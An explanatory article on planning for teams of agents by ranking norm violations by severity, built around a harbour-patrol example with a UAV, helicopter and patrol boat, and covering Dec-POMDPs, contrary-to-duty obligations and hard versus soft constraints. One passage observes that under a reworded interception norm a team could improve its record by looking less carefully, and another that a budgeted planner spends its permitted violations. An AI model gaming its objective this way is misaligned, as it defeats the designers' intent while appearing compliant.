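# Ranking norm violations by severity as a planning objective for teams of agents

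## The planning problem and the harbour example

Ranking norm violations by severity is a way to plan for a team of agents, such as robots, vehicles or computer programs, that cannot always obey their norms. The designer writes down the norms, ranks every situation the team could get into by how badly it breaks them, and computes a plan whose first priority is to avoid the worst situations. *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning* (Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, 2017) gives the fullest account of the method. The article appeared online in July 2017 and in the journal's 2018 volume.

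The task is hard because the agents often cannot do what the norms require. An action may fail, or there may be more duties than agents. Sometimes a small violation now is the best way to prevent a serious one later. Doing nothing can also lead to a violation, because the world may change even when the agents do not act. Each agent sees only its own part of the scene and must act without knowing for certain what the others have seen or are about to do. The plan must therefore specify in advance what each agent does in every situation it might meet, including those where the team has already broken a norm.

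A norm here is a statement of what agents ought or ought not to bring about, and which they are able to violate. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes norms from constraints, which agents cannot violate. In planning, the corresponding distinction is between soft and hard constraints. The paper uses "disobedience" only for intentional violations. Intention makes no difference to the planner, which treats the same norm as violated whether agents attempt an interception and fail or never attempt it.

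### The harbour and its norms

The standard example is a harbour with a restricted offshore area that only authorised vessels may enter. A drone (unmanned aerial vehicle, UAV), a helicopter and a patrol boat protect it against unauthorised boats. Five norms govern the team, written in the form O(p | q), which means that p ought to hold whenever q holds. The symbol ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true, ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or".

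- O1: the UAV monitors the restricted area. O(m_u | ⊤)
- O2: if the UAV does not monitor it, the helicopter does. O(m_h | ¬m_u)
- O3: at least one agent intercepts an unauthorised boat. O(i_u ∨ i_b ∨ i_h | ⊤)
- O4: if no agent intercepts it, someone reports the incursion to headquarters. O(rep | ¬(i_u ∨ i_b ∨ i_h))
- O5: the UAV does not reveal its position. O(¬r_u | ⊤)

The letters m, i and r stand for monitoring, intercepting and having one's position revealed. The letter after the underscore names the agent, with u for the UAV, h for the helicopter and b for the patrol boat. O2 and O4 are contrary-to-duty obligations. In the definition that van der Torre and Tan use, these come into force only once agents have violated another obligation.

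The formulas are slightly simpler than the norms as worded. O3 has the condition ⊤ because the example assumes that an unauthorised boat is already in the area. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues note in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, which uses an earlier version of the scenario, that a variable "boat" could remove this assumption and turn O3 into O(i_u ∨ i_b ∨ i_h | boat). The condition of O4 would then need "boat" as well. Otherwise O4 would require a report to headquarters even when there is no boat to intercept.

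The wording of O3 also changed between the two papers. In the earlier paper, the duty to intercept arises when an unauthorised vessel is in the area, but in the later one it arises only when an agent detects the vessel. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse the norms, because under the later wording a team that misses a vessel violates nothing except, perhaps, the norms on monitoring, and could improve its record by looking less carefully.

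Besides the norms there are causal links, which no agent can break. A UAV that intercepts a boat thereby reveals its position (i_u → r_u), and the helicopter cannot monitor and intercept at the same time (¬m_h ∨ ¬i_h). A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to all the variables that respects these links. Seven variables allow 2⁷ = 128 assignments, and the two links leave 72 of them. The earlier version has four further restrictions:

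- the UAV cannot monitor and intercept at once either;
- the UAV and the helicopter never monitor together;
- no more than one agent intercepts;
- nobody reports a boat that an agent is intercepting.

With all six in force, 24 worlds remain. Gasparini and colleagues concede that the last three additions are operating procedures and so are really norms, which they treat as causal only to keep the example small.

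An obligation O(p | q) is violated in a world where q is true and p is false, so checking a world for violations is mechanical. In the world that both papers label w3, the UAV monitors, someone reports, and every other variable is false. This world violates only O3, because nobody intercepts; the report satisfies O4. In w16, the UAV intercepts with its position revealed while the helicopter monitors, which violates O1 and O5 but complies with O2, O3 and O4. Counting violations would rank w3 above w16. The harbour's designers want the opposite ranking, because failing to stop an intruder is worse than revealing the UAV's position. They can specify this with a severity order over the norms.

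The team cannot always avoid violations. Suppose only the UAV and the helicopter are on duty and one of them has detected a boat. If the helicopter intercepts while the UAV goes on monitoring, no norm is violated. If the UAV intercepts, its position is revealed, whatever the helicopter does. If both go on monitoring, each perhaps counting on the other, the boat may be neither intercepted nor reported. Gasparini and colleagues point out that if the helicopter is low on fuel, the team must choose between violating O5 at least once and violating O3.

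The experiments use three versions of the harbour. In the first, two agents (the UAV and the helicopter) face three unauthorised boats. They cannot intercept all three at once, so when all three are inside, the best they can do is have one agent intercept a boat while the other reports. In the second version, the patrol boat joins them and there are only two intruders. The team can then comply fully, with the patrol boat and the helicopter intercepting one intruder each while the UAV keeps watch. The third version has three agents and three intruders, and when all the intruders are inside, the team must give up either an interception or the surveillance.

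### The model: a Dec-POMDP

Possible worlds describe a situation at one moment, but a plan needs a model of how situations follow one another and what each agent can see. The model used here is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) still uses it as the basic model of cooperative teams. Its parts are listed below, with the harbour figures from the experiments of Gasparini and colleagues.

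| Part | What it specifies | In the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents (I) | The members of the team | UAV and helicopter; in two of the three versions also the patrol boat |
| States (S) | Every condition the environment can be in | Where the agents and unauthorised boats are, who is monitoring, which interceptions and reports are under way, whether the UAV's position is known |
| Initial belief (b₀) | The probability of each state at the start | Certainty: all agents in the restricted area, none monitoring, all unauthorised boats outside |
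| Actions (Aᵢ) | What agent i can do in one step; one action per agent makes a joint action | Monitor, intercept a particular boat, report, move between areas |
| Transition probabilities (Pₛ) | The chance of each next state, given the present state and the joint action | Interceptions and reports succeed with probability 0.8 and take two steps; per step, a boat outside enters with probability 0.11 and a boat inside leaves with probability 0.3 |
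| Observations (Eᵢ) | What agent i can perceive after a step | Its own location; boats and, at times, teammates in the same area |
| Observation probabilities (Pₑ) | The chance of each set of observations, given the joint action and the state it led to | An agent sees an unauthorised boat in its area with probability 0.15, or 0.75 if it is monitoring |
| Reward (R) | The value to the whole team of a joint action in a state | A penalty that depends on how badly the state breaks the norms |
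| Horizon (H) | The number of steps until the end | 20 |

A boat that starts outside enters at least once in 20 steps with probability 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%, so the team should expect intruders. If nobody interferes, a boat in the long run spends 0.11/(0.11 + 0.3), or roughly 27%, of its time inside. Three boats that move independently are then all inside in about one step out of fifty. This situation, which overwhelms the two-agent team, is uncommon, but a team whose plan ignored it would eventually face it.

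The observation figures show what it means to have no shared view. Let the UAV be monitoring and the helicopter be in the same area without monitoring, with an unauthorised boat present. If what one agent sees is independent of what the other sees, then in 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64%, of such steps the UAV sees the boat and the helicopter does not. The UAV cannot tell which case it is in. Nor can it simply ask: *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) describes the agents of a Dec-POMDP as unable to share information explicitly. The assumption is less artificial than it may look. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of two robots pushing a box together, for whom every message costs time they could have spent pushing. (The date is that of an online copy; a journal version appeared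 in 2002.)

A history is the sequence of joint actions and states in one execution of a plan: what everyone did and what really happened. No agent has access to it. What agent i has is its local history, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. A local policy is a rule that maps each local history to an action, or to probabilities of actions, and a joint policy consists of one local policy for each agent. The designer computes all the local policies together beforehand, and the agents then carry them out separately. In an ordinary Dec-POMDP the best joint policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, which in the harbour means the expected value of

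R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s₁₉, a₁₉),

where sₜ is the state and aₜ the joint action at step t.

Gasparini and colleagues sketch a local policy that might be sensible for the UAV. If it sees a single boat and its partner is a helicopter, it most likely keeps monitoring and leaves the boat to the helicopter. If it sees several boats, it becomes more likely to intercept or report one itself. How well this policy works depends on the helicopter's policy, so the designer cannot work out the two separately.

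Partial views also make the computation hard. Amato explains that if every agent could see the full state, one could solve the problem as if for a single decision-maker and give each agent its part of the solution. Bernstein and colleagues proved that without this full view, no algorithm solves every finite-horizon case in polynomial time, even with only two agents. Gasparini and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that finds good joint policies but doesn't guarantee that they are the best.

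### Where the approach came from

One of its two sources is deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, specifically the branch that explains obligations through a preference ordering of possible worlds. Parent's chapter on this branch lists treatments of contrary-to-duty obligations from van Fraassen's in 1972 onwards. The harbour papers start from one such system, Prohairetic Deontic Logic. *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory* defines the obligation O(p | q) as true when no world with q but without p is preferred to a world with both, and the preferred worlds among those with q are worlds with p. O2 fits this definition because, among the worlds where the UAV is not monitoring, the preferred ones are those where the helicopter is. The same paper already discussed how such a logic relates to decision theory, but a preference among worlds does not by itself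 determine how a team should act when actions fail and views differ.

The researchers then drew on a second field, planning under uncertainty, and combined it with the first in stages. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2015) ranked the possible worlds of the harbour by severity in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, a paper from a workshop held in Paris in May 2014. They passed the ranking to a model checker, a program that tests whether a model of a system has a given property. The checker could then test whether the team was able to intercept or report every boat without passing through a state above a given level of severity. This method could test an existing plan but could not compute a new one.

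In the two-page abstract *Decision Theoretic Norm-Governed Planning*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues (2016) built the reward of a Dec-POMDP from the ranks of its states instead of real numbers, and named the result a Normative Dec-POMDP, or N-Dec-POMDP. They also allowed norms with deadlines, which can't be checked from a single state, so each state had to include a record of which norms were pending. The long article of 2017 and 2018 returned to norms that a single state either satisfies or violates, and gave the full method for getting from the list of norms to the joint policy.

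In order, the steps of the procedure are:

1. Decide which requirements are hard and which are soft.
2. Write the norms, including those that apply after a violation.
3. Rank the possible worlds by the severity of their violations.
4. Turn the ranking into a reward.
5. Compute a joint policy.
6. Provide for recovery from violations.
7. Check the ranking and the plan.

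## Deciding which requirements are hard and which are soft

A hard constraint removes every joint policy under which the team could violate it, and the policies that remain form the admissible set. A soft constraint ranks policies without removing any, so that the planner prefers those that break the constraint less often or less badly. A planner with both kinds of constraint looks for the policy in the admissible set that does best on the soft constraints.

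If the designer gives a soft constraint too much importance, the planner picks a worse policy than it could have. If she makes too many constraints hard, no policy may satisfy them all. A hard constraint also ignores the degree of violation, so it rules out a policy that breaks it once in a thousand runs as well as one that breaks it at every step.

### Causal facts, regimentation and enforcement

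Some requirements that look like hard norms are causal facts rather than norms, because they hold whatever the agents decide. For example, the UAV exposes its position when it intercepts a boat. Such facts belong in the description of the world, with the transition probabilities.

Regimentation means that the designer blocks violations of a norm. Enforcement means that agents can break the norm, but someone detects violations and responds to them, for instance with a sanction. *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre) treats the choice between the two as part of the general problem of getting agents to comply. *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with public transport. A passenger can board a train without a ticket but risks an inspection and a fine, whereas a metro station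 has barriers that open only for ticket holders. A determined passenger can still break the barrier, so regimentation in the physical world usually makes violations rare but seldom impossible.

Regimentation works better for prohibitions than for duties to act. A designer can block an action, but to guarantee a duty she would have to make the agent act and ensure that it succeeds. In the harbour, O1 to O4 all require somebody to do something. Only O5, which prohibits the UAV from revealing its position, is a plausible candidate for regimentation, and the designer could partly regiment it by removing interception from the UAV's actions. But if the helicopter is then low on fuel and no patrol boat is on duty, nobody can intercept, so preventing a mild violation guarantees a severe one.

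Andrighetto and colleagues take another objection from earlier work on normative systems. A specification that rules out illegal behaviour does not define what should happen if that behaviour occurs anyway. A planner's model then omits the states that follow a violation, so the policy contains no instructions for them.

Enforcement requires monitoring, as Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith (2018) point out, and it fails if violations go unnoticed or if agents can block the sanctions. The severity method also assumes that violations remain possible, but it needs no monitoring or sanctions. The designer computes the agents' policies, so she can take violations into account before the agents act.

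### Operating procedures coded as facts

Regimentation takes almost no effort with a planner, because the designer only has to delete some worlds or actions, which also makes the problem smaller. In the 2015 harbour paper, Gasparini and colleagues coded three operating procedures as causal constraints (against joint monitoring, double interception and reports on a boat that an agent is intercepting). These three constraints delete 36 of the 60 possible worlds that the genuine causal links allow.

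The shortcut does little harm in a small example of how to rank worlds, but a planner that treated the procedures as facts would miss useful plans, because the worlds in which they happen would not exist in its model. In one such plan, a second agent independently tries to intercept a boat, which, at the success rates from the later experiments, raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. In another, a second agent monitors, which raises the chance of seeing the boat from 0.75 to about 0.94 per step. In a third, one agent reports while another intercepts, which lowers the chance that the boat is neither intercepted nor reported from 0.2 to 0.04, again assuming independence.

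The model would also be false, because two agents with separate views may set out after the same boat by accident, and nothing physical stops them. If this is impossible in the model, the computed policies don't provide for it.

A simple repair is to write the procedure as a norm. In their later paper, Gasparini and colleagues discuss a variant of the surveillance example that does this for one of these procedures. The norm is O(¬m_h | m_u), which means that if the UAV is monitoring, the helicopter ought not to be. A world where both monitor is then possible but counts as a violation. It is worse than a world where only the UAV monitors, better than one where nobody does, and not comparable with one where only the helicopter does.

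### When no plan is admissible

Suppose the designer makes O3 a hard requirement and applies it to each boat separately, so that a policy is admissible only if it never leaves an intruder without an interceptor. In the version with two agents and three boats, the team cannot intercept all three at once, so no policy is admissible. If the boats move independently and nobody interferes, all three are inside together at some point in nearly one in five 20-step runs. Quick interceptions may make this rarer but can't rule it out, because all three boats can enter in the same step, with probability 0.11³, or about 0.13%.

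The planner can then only report that there is no solution. The designer learns that her requirements are too strict, which is useful during design, but the team gets no guidance. Having one agent intercept while the other reports is plainly better than having both fly home, yet the hard constraint rules out both policies without ranking them.

Adding more agents would not solve this. With one boat and one monitoring agent, the chance that the agent sees the boat at the first look and that the first attempt at interception succeeds is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. More looks and attempts raise that probability, but never to 1. When actions can fail, a hard constraint on an outcome tends to rule out every plan.

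Enforcing a hard norm can also leave a system with no permitted next state partway through a run. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study guards, functions that block some of the possible next states based on the history so far. A guard is deadlock-free if it always leaves at least one next state open. In one of their examples, the system starts at a fork. One branch passes through two harmless states and then ends in a violation, while the other leads to a compliant state where the system can stay forever. A guard that checked only whether the next state was compliant would let the system enter the first branch, and two steps later it would have to either allow the violation or bring the system to a standstill. To avoid this, the guard must look far enough ahead to block the first step into that branch.

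Alechina and colleagues show that a guard with enough lookahead can enforce norms of the form "this must never happen" without blocking any compliant run. They also note that some norms cannot be enforced at all on a given system. Guards are a poor fit for the harbour because they could block the agents' actions but not the intruders'.

The obvious response is to make O3 soft, but the designer must then decide how much a violation should count. PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems, gained soft constraints in version PDDL3, where Gerevini and Long called them preferences. A preference is a true-or-false formula that a plan satisfies or violates. As Gasparini and colleagues describe it, the designer must also supply a numerical metric for the planner to optimise, such as a weight for each violated preference.

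Bienvenu and colleagues avoided weights by ranking the constraints by priority, so that each constraint takes precedence over all those below it. According to Gasparini and colleagues, this method does not account for how many times a plan violates each constraint. It also assumes a single agent whose actions always have the expected result, so it would need considerable extension before it could help the harbour team.

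### A budget on expected cost

Constrained Dec-POMDPs take a middle course. Wu, Jennings and Chen (2012), in *Sample-Based Policy Iteration for Constrained DEC-POMDPs*, introduced them for teams with limited resources, such as battery-powered UAVs that search for survivors after a disaster. The model keeps the ordinary reward and adds one or more cost functions Cₖ, none of which is ever negative, each with an upper bound cₖ. The planner looks for the joint policy with the highest expected total reward among those that satisfy, for every k,

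E[ Cₖ(s₀, a₀) + Cₖ(s₁, a₁) + … ] ≤ cₖ,

where the sum runs over all the steps of a run. The constraint is hard in the sense that it removes policies. What it limits, though, is an average over runs.

If each violation of a norm counts as 1, a budget of 0.1 allows the team an average of 0.1 violations per run. A policy can meet this budget by committing one violation in 10% of its runs, ten violations in 1% of its runs, or a violation at each of the 20 steps in one run out of 200. A port authority would hardly regard these policies as equivalent, even though their average number of violations is the same.

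Only a budget of zero behaves like an ordinary hard constraint. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero, and then the admissible set may again be empty. A designer who wants to limit the chance of any violation to 10% can assign a cost only to the first violation in each run, but the state must then record whether a violation has already happened. After that first violation, the constraint gives the team no further reason to comply.

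Gasparini and colleagues write that the algorithm of Wu and colleagues excludes all solutions that violate a constraint. This is right if a solution means a policy and a violation means an expected cost above the bound, but individual runs may still exceed the bound. In the abstract of their 2012 paper, Wu and colleagues claim only "less chance of constraint violation" than the leading earlier method.

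A budget also permits deliberate violations. The planner maximises reward within the limit, so it will use the whole budget whenever doing so increases reward. Suppose one policy earns a high reward with 0.2 expected violations, another earns a low reward with none, and the budget is 0.1. The planner may do best by using each policy half of the time. Wu and colleagues use randomised policies partly because deterministic ones can fall short of the optimum in constrained problems. Using the whole budget makes sense for battery charge, since unused charge is worth little at the end of a mission. It is odd for norms, because nobody wants the team to use up its permitted violations.

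Researchers still use this form of constraint. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), a team minimises one expected long-term cost subject to bounds on others, and *SafeDiSTL* (2026) gives cooperating agents a shared cost with a budget for each run. The number of violations a budget allows can depend on how the agents' costs are combined. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), in which five agents defend a simulated computer network, adds the costs up, while *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) takes their mean. If each violation adds 1 only to the cost of the agent that committed it, then with five agents it adds 1 to the sum but 0.2 to the mean. A budget of 0.1 therefore allows an average of 0.1 violations per run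 when costs are summed and 0.5 when they are averaged.

### The top level of a ranking

A lexicographic objective, which compares plans on the worst rank first, needs neither weights nor a budget. The worst rank acts like a hard constraint whenever the team can avoid it. If at least one policy never reaches that rank, any policy that may reach it loses the comparison, however well it does on the lower ranks. The planner therefore chooses among the same policies that a hard constraint would have left. The same holds for the two worst ranks if the team can avoid both, and for every rank if it can comply fully. If the team cannot avoid even the worst rank, the planner can still look for the policies that reach it least.

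The invented figures below show the difference. They give the average number of steps per run that four policies spend in each of three kinds of violation, with the worst kind on the left.

| Policy | Boat neither intercepted nor reported | Boat reported but not intercepted | UAV's position revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0 |

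A hard constraint against the worst violation rejects all four. A budget of 0.1 on the same violation admits A, B and C, and if the reward penalises the other two violations, the planner picks C. With the lexicographic objective, the planner narrows the choice to A and B, which tie at 0.05, and then picks A because of the second column.

If we add a policy E with the figures 0, 3.0 and 6.0, the hard constraint admits only E and the lexicographic objective also picks E, while the budgeted planner still picks C. Choosing E removes 0.05 steps of the worst violation but makes the other two figures much higher. A hard constraint and the top level of a lexicographic objective both require this trade however large the increase, so the designer should reserve them for violations she is sure justify it.

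One algorithm by Gasparini and colleagues turns soft levels into hard constraints. It improves the worst level first, then adds a constraint that stops later improvements from undoing the result, and moves on to the next level. Each constraint is set at a value already known to be achievable. The equivalence with a hard constraint holds for exactly optimal policies, but an approximate solver may return a policy that reaches the worst rank even though a better one would have avoided it.

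### The case for hard limits

Hard limits still have advantages over a ranking, mainly predictability. Suppose the harbour authority forbids the UAV to fly over the town. Residents can rely on a hard limit without knowing the ranking or the probabilities, but if the limit is a ranked norm, the UAV will fly over the town whenever this prevents something worse.

A hard limit also prevents trades between violations of the same rank. The lexicographic planner never accepts a worse violation to avoid lesser ones, however many there are, but it does accept one violation to avoid others of equal rank. If committing one violation now averts a 60% chance of two equally bad violations later, the expected count falls from 1.2 to 1, so the planner commits it. That may well be right, but it depends on the 60% estimate, which may be wrong. A flat prohibition on the action rules out the trade whatever the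 estimate is.

The objections are infeasibility and uncertainty, as the empty admissible set showed. They apply much more strongly to limits on outcomes than to limits on actions. No agent can guarantee that every boat is intercepted, but an agent can guarantee that it won't take a particular action if it has another action available and can tell from its own local history that the prohibition applies. The agents in the harbour experiments observe their own location, so a ban on flying over the town would pass this test. A ban on intercepting within a kilometre of a hidden swimmer would fail it because the agents couldn't tell when the ban applied.

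This suggests making limits on actions hard and limits on outcomes soft. The rule is imperfect, because a hard limit on an action can lead to a terrible outcome. For example, agents forbidden to cross the town can't reach an intruder if that is the only route. Whoever sets the limit accepts this risk in advance.

### A procedure for sorting requirements

The designer can take the requirements one at a time and ask the following questions.

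1. Could the agents break the requirement if they tried, or by accident? If not, it is a causal fact and belongs in the model of the world. "We never do that" is not a reason to answer no.
2. Does it limit a resource that the team uses up over a run? If an average over many runs is acceptable, a budget is suitable. The designer should write down which individual runs the budget permits before she settles on the number.
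3. Does it forbid an action that the agent can recognise and always avoid? Only then is it a candidate for a hard constraint.
4. Do all the hard constraints together leave each agent at least one action in every situation? The designer should test this in the worst cases, for example with all intruders inside and one agent out of service. A set of constraints that suits three agents may leave no options for two.
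5. Would she keep the limit even if breaking it were the only way to prevent the worst outcome on her list? If she hesitates, the requirement is soft and belongs near the top of the ranking.
6. Is there something the team should do after breaking it? If so, the states after a violation must stay in the model, and the requirement needs a companion norm, a contrary-to-duty obligation, that applies to them.

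Requirements that pass none of the tests for facts, budgets or hard limits stay soft. For the harbour, with the flight ban and a fuel reserve added as further examples, the procedure gives this result:

| Requirement | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A UAV that intercepts reveals its position | Causal fact | No agent can prevent it |
| The helicopter does not monitor and intercept at once | Causal fact | It is unable to |
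| The UAV does not fly over the town | Hard constraint | The UAV knows where it is and can always stay away |
| Only one aircraft monitors at a time | Soft, low severity | Both can monitor, and sometimes it helps |
| The UAV does not reveal its position (O5) | Soft, low severity | Blocking interception could cause a worse violation |
| Some agent intercepts each intruder (O3) | Soft, high severity | No plan guarantees it |
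| Each aircraft returns with a fuel reserve | Budget, or soft norm | The reserve can be broken, and fuel use adds up over the run |

Fuel needs more than one entry because it is a causal fact that an aircraft with an empty tank cannot fly, while the reserve is a requirement the team can break. A budget on expected consumption limits the average but allows some aircraft to return with less than the reserve. To control individual flights, the planner has to know how much fuel each aircraft has left. Wu and colleagues argue that simply adding such constraints to the state space would not work, because consumption accumulates and depends on both states and actions. A state variable that records the fuel used so far would handle both problems, but it multiplies the number of states. Tracking ten fuel levels for each of three aircraft makes the state space up to a thousand times larger.

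## Writing norms that say what to do after a violation

Once the designer decides that a requirement is soft, she has to write it in a form a program can check. A conditional obligation O(p | q) has a content, p, and a condition, q. Prohibitions don't need their own form, because "p is forbidden whenever q holds" means the same as O(¬p | q). Permissions don't need one either, since Gasparini and colleagues treat everything the norms don't forbid as permitted.

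Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, illustrate duties that follow a violation with the regulations for a holiday cottage. Fences are forbidden, but any fence that somebody puts up anyway has to be white. Let f stand for "there is a fence" and w for "there is a white fence":

- O(¬f | ⊤)
- O(w | f)

The ban on fences is the primary duty. The duty to have a white fence is contrary-to-duty, because its condition is a breach of the ban. To write such a pair, the designer takes the state that the primary duty rules out and makes it the condition of a second duty, which requires whatever would make the breach less bad. In the harbour, O1 and O2 form such a pair, and so do O3 and O4. The designer can also extend the chain. If the radio might fail, she could require a flare whenever nobody intercepts or reports the boat.

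Exceptions look like norms for what to do after a violation when written in English, but they work differently. Prakken and Sergot add a third rule to the cottage example: if the cottage is by the sea, there may be a fence. An owner by the sea who puts up a fence violates nothing. An inland owner who puts up a white fence follows the colour rule but still violates the ban on fences, and has to pay any fine for it. Van der Torre (1997) writes in *Reasoning About Obligations* that a violated obligation remains in force and is only "no longer a cue for action".

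The designer should therefore write an exception into the condition of the primary duty, as in O(¬f | ¬sea), but leave that condition unchanged when adding a contrary-to-duty norm. If the UAV is excused from monitoring while it refuels, O1 becomes O(m_u | ¬refuel). If the helicopter's watch is only second best, O1 stays the same and O2 applies when O1 is violated.

### Why standard deontic logic goes wrong

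Standard deontic logic has an unconditional obligation operator, O. Op is true if p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world where all is as it should be. If A logically implies B, then OA implies OB, so someone who ought not to kill also ought not to kill by strangling. The logic also rules out conflicting obligations, so OA and O¬A are never both true.

Now suppose that the cottage has a fence.

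1. O¬f (there ought to be no fence)
2. f → Ow (if there is a fence, there ought to be a white one)
3. f (there is a fence)
4. Ow, from 2 and 3
5. Of, from 4, because a white fence is a fence
6. Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other.

The regulations are sensible, but the logic makes them inconsistent as soon as somebody breaks one. Forrester's puzzle of the gentle murderer (do not kill, but if you kill, kill gently) has the same structure. Prakken and Sergot point out that separating the time of the violation from the time of the remedy doesn't help, since the killing and its gentleness happen at the same time.

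Chisholm's puzzle reaches a contradiction by another route. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* tells it with a promise to help a friend: you ought to keep it; if you keep it, you ought not to apologise; if you don't, you ought to; and you don't keep it. The harbour yields the same puzzle once the designer adds the procedure that only one aircraft monitors at a time. The norms are then:

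- M1: the UAV monitors. O(m_u | ⊤)
- M2: if the UAV monitors, the helicopter does not. O(¬m_h | m_u)
- M3: if the UAV does not monitor, the helicopter does. O(m_h | ¬m_u)

M1 and M3 are the same as O1 and O2. In standard deontic logic, M1, M2 and M3 become Om_u, O(m_u → ¬m_h) and ¬m_u → Om_h. M1 and M2 together give O¬m_h. If the UAV is not monitoring (¬m_u), M3 also gives Om_h, so the helicopter both ought to monitor and ought not to.

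The encyclopedia describes several quick repairs, and none works well. A logician could drop the principle that rules out conflicting obligations, but in logics of this family a single conflict then makes everything obligatory, including ditching the helicopter in the sea. Another option is to rewrite M3 as O(¬m_u → m_h), but this already follows from Om_u, so the backup duty would add nothing to the primary one.

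The results can be strange even without a contradiction. If nobody intercepts the boat, O3 and O4 together imply that the team ought both to intercept it and to make the report meant only for boats nobody intercepts. Prakken and Sergot call this the pragmatic oddity.

They say the gentle murderer paradox arises because standard deontic logic sorts worlds only into ideal and non-ideal ones. Every world with a fence is non-ideal, so the logic cannot express that a white fence is better than a green one.

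### Ordering the worlds instead

The alternative, which goes back to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis, is to order all worlds from better to worse and count O(p | q) as true if p holds in all the best worlds where q holds. For the cottage, the order is no fence, then a white fence, then a fence of another colour. The best worlds overall have no fence, so O(¬f | ⊤) is true. The best worlds with a fence have a white one, so O(w | f) is also true. The two statements are about the best members of different sets of worlds, so they can't contradict each other. Line 4 of the derivation no longer follows, since we can't infer O(w | ⊤) from O(w | f) and the presence of a fence when the best worlds overall have no fence.

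Van der Torre and Tan's Prohairetic Deontic Logic adds the requirement that no q-world without p is preferred to a q-world with p. This also constrains the worlds below the best ones, where contrary-to-duty norms apply.

A still stronger definition would require every complying world to be better than every violating one. This would cause what *Prohairetic Deontic Logic and Qualitative Decision Theory* calls the strong preference problem. If the UAV monitors with its position revealed in one world and stays hidden without monitoring in another, O1 would require the first world to be better and O5 would require the second to be. Van der Torre and Tan's weaker condition allows the two worlds to be incomparable.

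In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics* (2026), Parent writes that preference orderings are particularly effective for contrary-to-duty reasoning, while systems that work from an explicit list of norms handle exceptions better. He illustrates the orderings' weakness with exceptions using an example from Horty. You ought not to eat with your fingers, but if you are served asparagus, you ought to. In the best worlds nobody eats with their fingers, and in the best asparagus worlds people do, so the best worlds contain no asparagus. This leads to the absurd conclusion that you ought not to be served asparagus. Parent's remedy is two orderings, one for how ideal a world is and another for how normal it is.

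### What the planner actually checks

Gasparini and colleagues say Prohairetic Deontic Logic inspired their semantics, but they test compliance with the ordinary propositional formula "not q, or p". This test gives the following results for O3 and O4.

| World | O3 (intercept) | O4 (otherwise report) | Violation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some agent intercepts | Complies | Complies | Empty |
| Nobody intercepts, someone reports | Violates | Complies | {O3} |
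| Nobody intercepts or reports | Violates | Violates | {O3, O4} |

O4 applies only in worlds that violate O3, so no world violates O4 alone. If nobody intercepts in two worlds that differ only in whether someone reports, the world without a report has the larger violation set and counts as worse. The designer gets this order from how she wrote the norms, without having to judge severity.

The proviso "otherwise alike" matters. Suppose only the UAV can report and the transmission reveals its position. Reporting then leads to the violations {O3, O5}, and silence to {O3, O4}. Neither set contains the other, so the designer has to decide whether violating O4 or O5 is worse.

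The puzzles of standard deontic logic can't arise here, because the planner never derives one obligation from another. It only checks which of the listed norms a world violates. It also treats the inland cottage correctly, because it still counts a white fence as a violation of the ban.

Much of the logic is lost, though, because O(p | q) and the unconditional O(¬q ∨ p | ⊤) are violated in exactly the same worlds. The designer could replace O4 with "somebody intercepts or reports" without changing anything. In standard deontic logic that norm follows from O3 and is redundant, which was the problem with the rewritten M3. It isn't redundant for the planner, because each norm has its own entry in the violation set. The two overlapping entries rank the worlds correctly, and the conditional form is mainly a convenience for the person who writes the norms.

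The extra requirement of Prohairetic Deontic Logic also fails once the designer adds a severity order. Without one, a world is preferred to another only if its violation set is a proper subset of the other's. A world that violates a norm can then never be preferred to a world that complies with it, so the requirement holds for every norm on the list. But the harbour's severity order ranks w16, where the UAV intercepts and the helicopter monitors, above w3, where the UAV monitors and nobody intercepts. Since a world without m_u is now preferred to a world with m_u, O(m_u | ⊤) is false by van der Torre and Tan's definition, even though O1 is on the list.

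All five harbour norms pass the simpler test of Hansson and Lewis when the three agents are available. The loss doesn't harm the planner, because the designers want interception to override monitoring, but it means that nobody should use the theorems of Prohairetic Deontic Logic to infer further duties from the finished ranking.

Contrary-to-duty norms can produce any ranking on their own, as Gasparini and colleagues concede. If L₁ describes the worlds on the best level, L₂ those on the next, and so on, the designer can write O(L₁ | ⊤), O(L₂ | ¬L₁), O(L₃ | ¬L₁ ∧ ¬L₂) and continue to the last level. A world on level 3 then violates only the first two norms. But the designer would have to know the whole ranking before writing the norms, and the ranking is what she wants to compute.

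### Norms that conflict with one another

Gasparini and colleagues assume that the norms don't logically conflict. They want the planner to handle functional conflicts, in which the norms are consistent but the agents or the environment make it impossible to satisfy them all.

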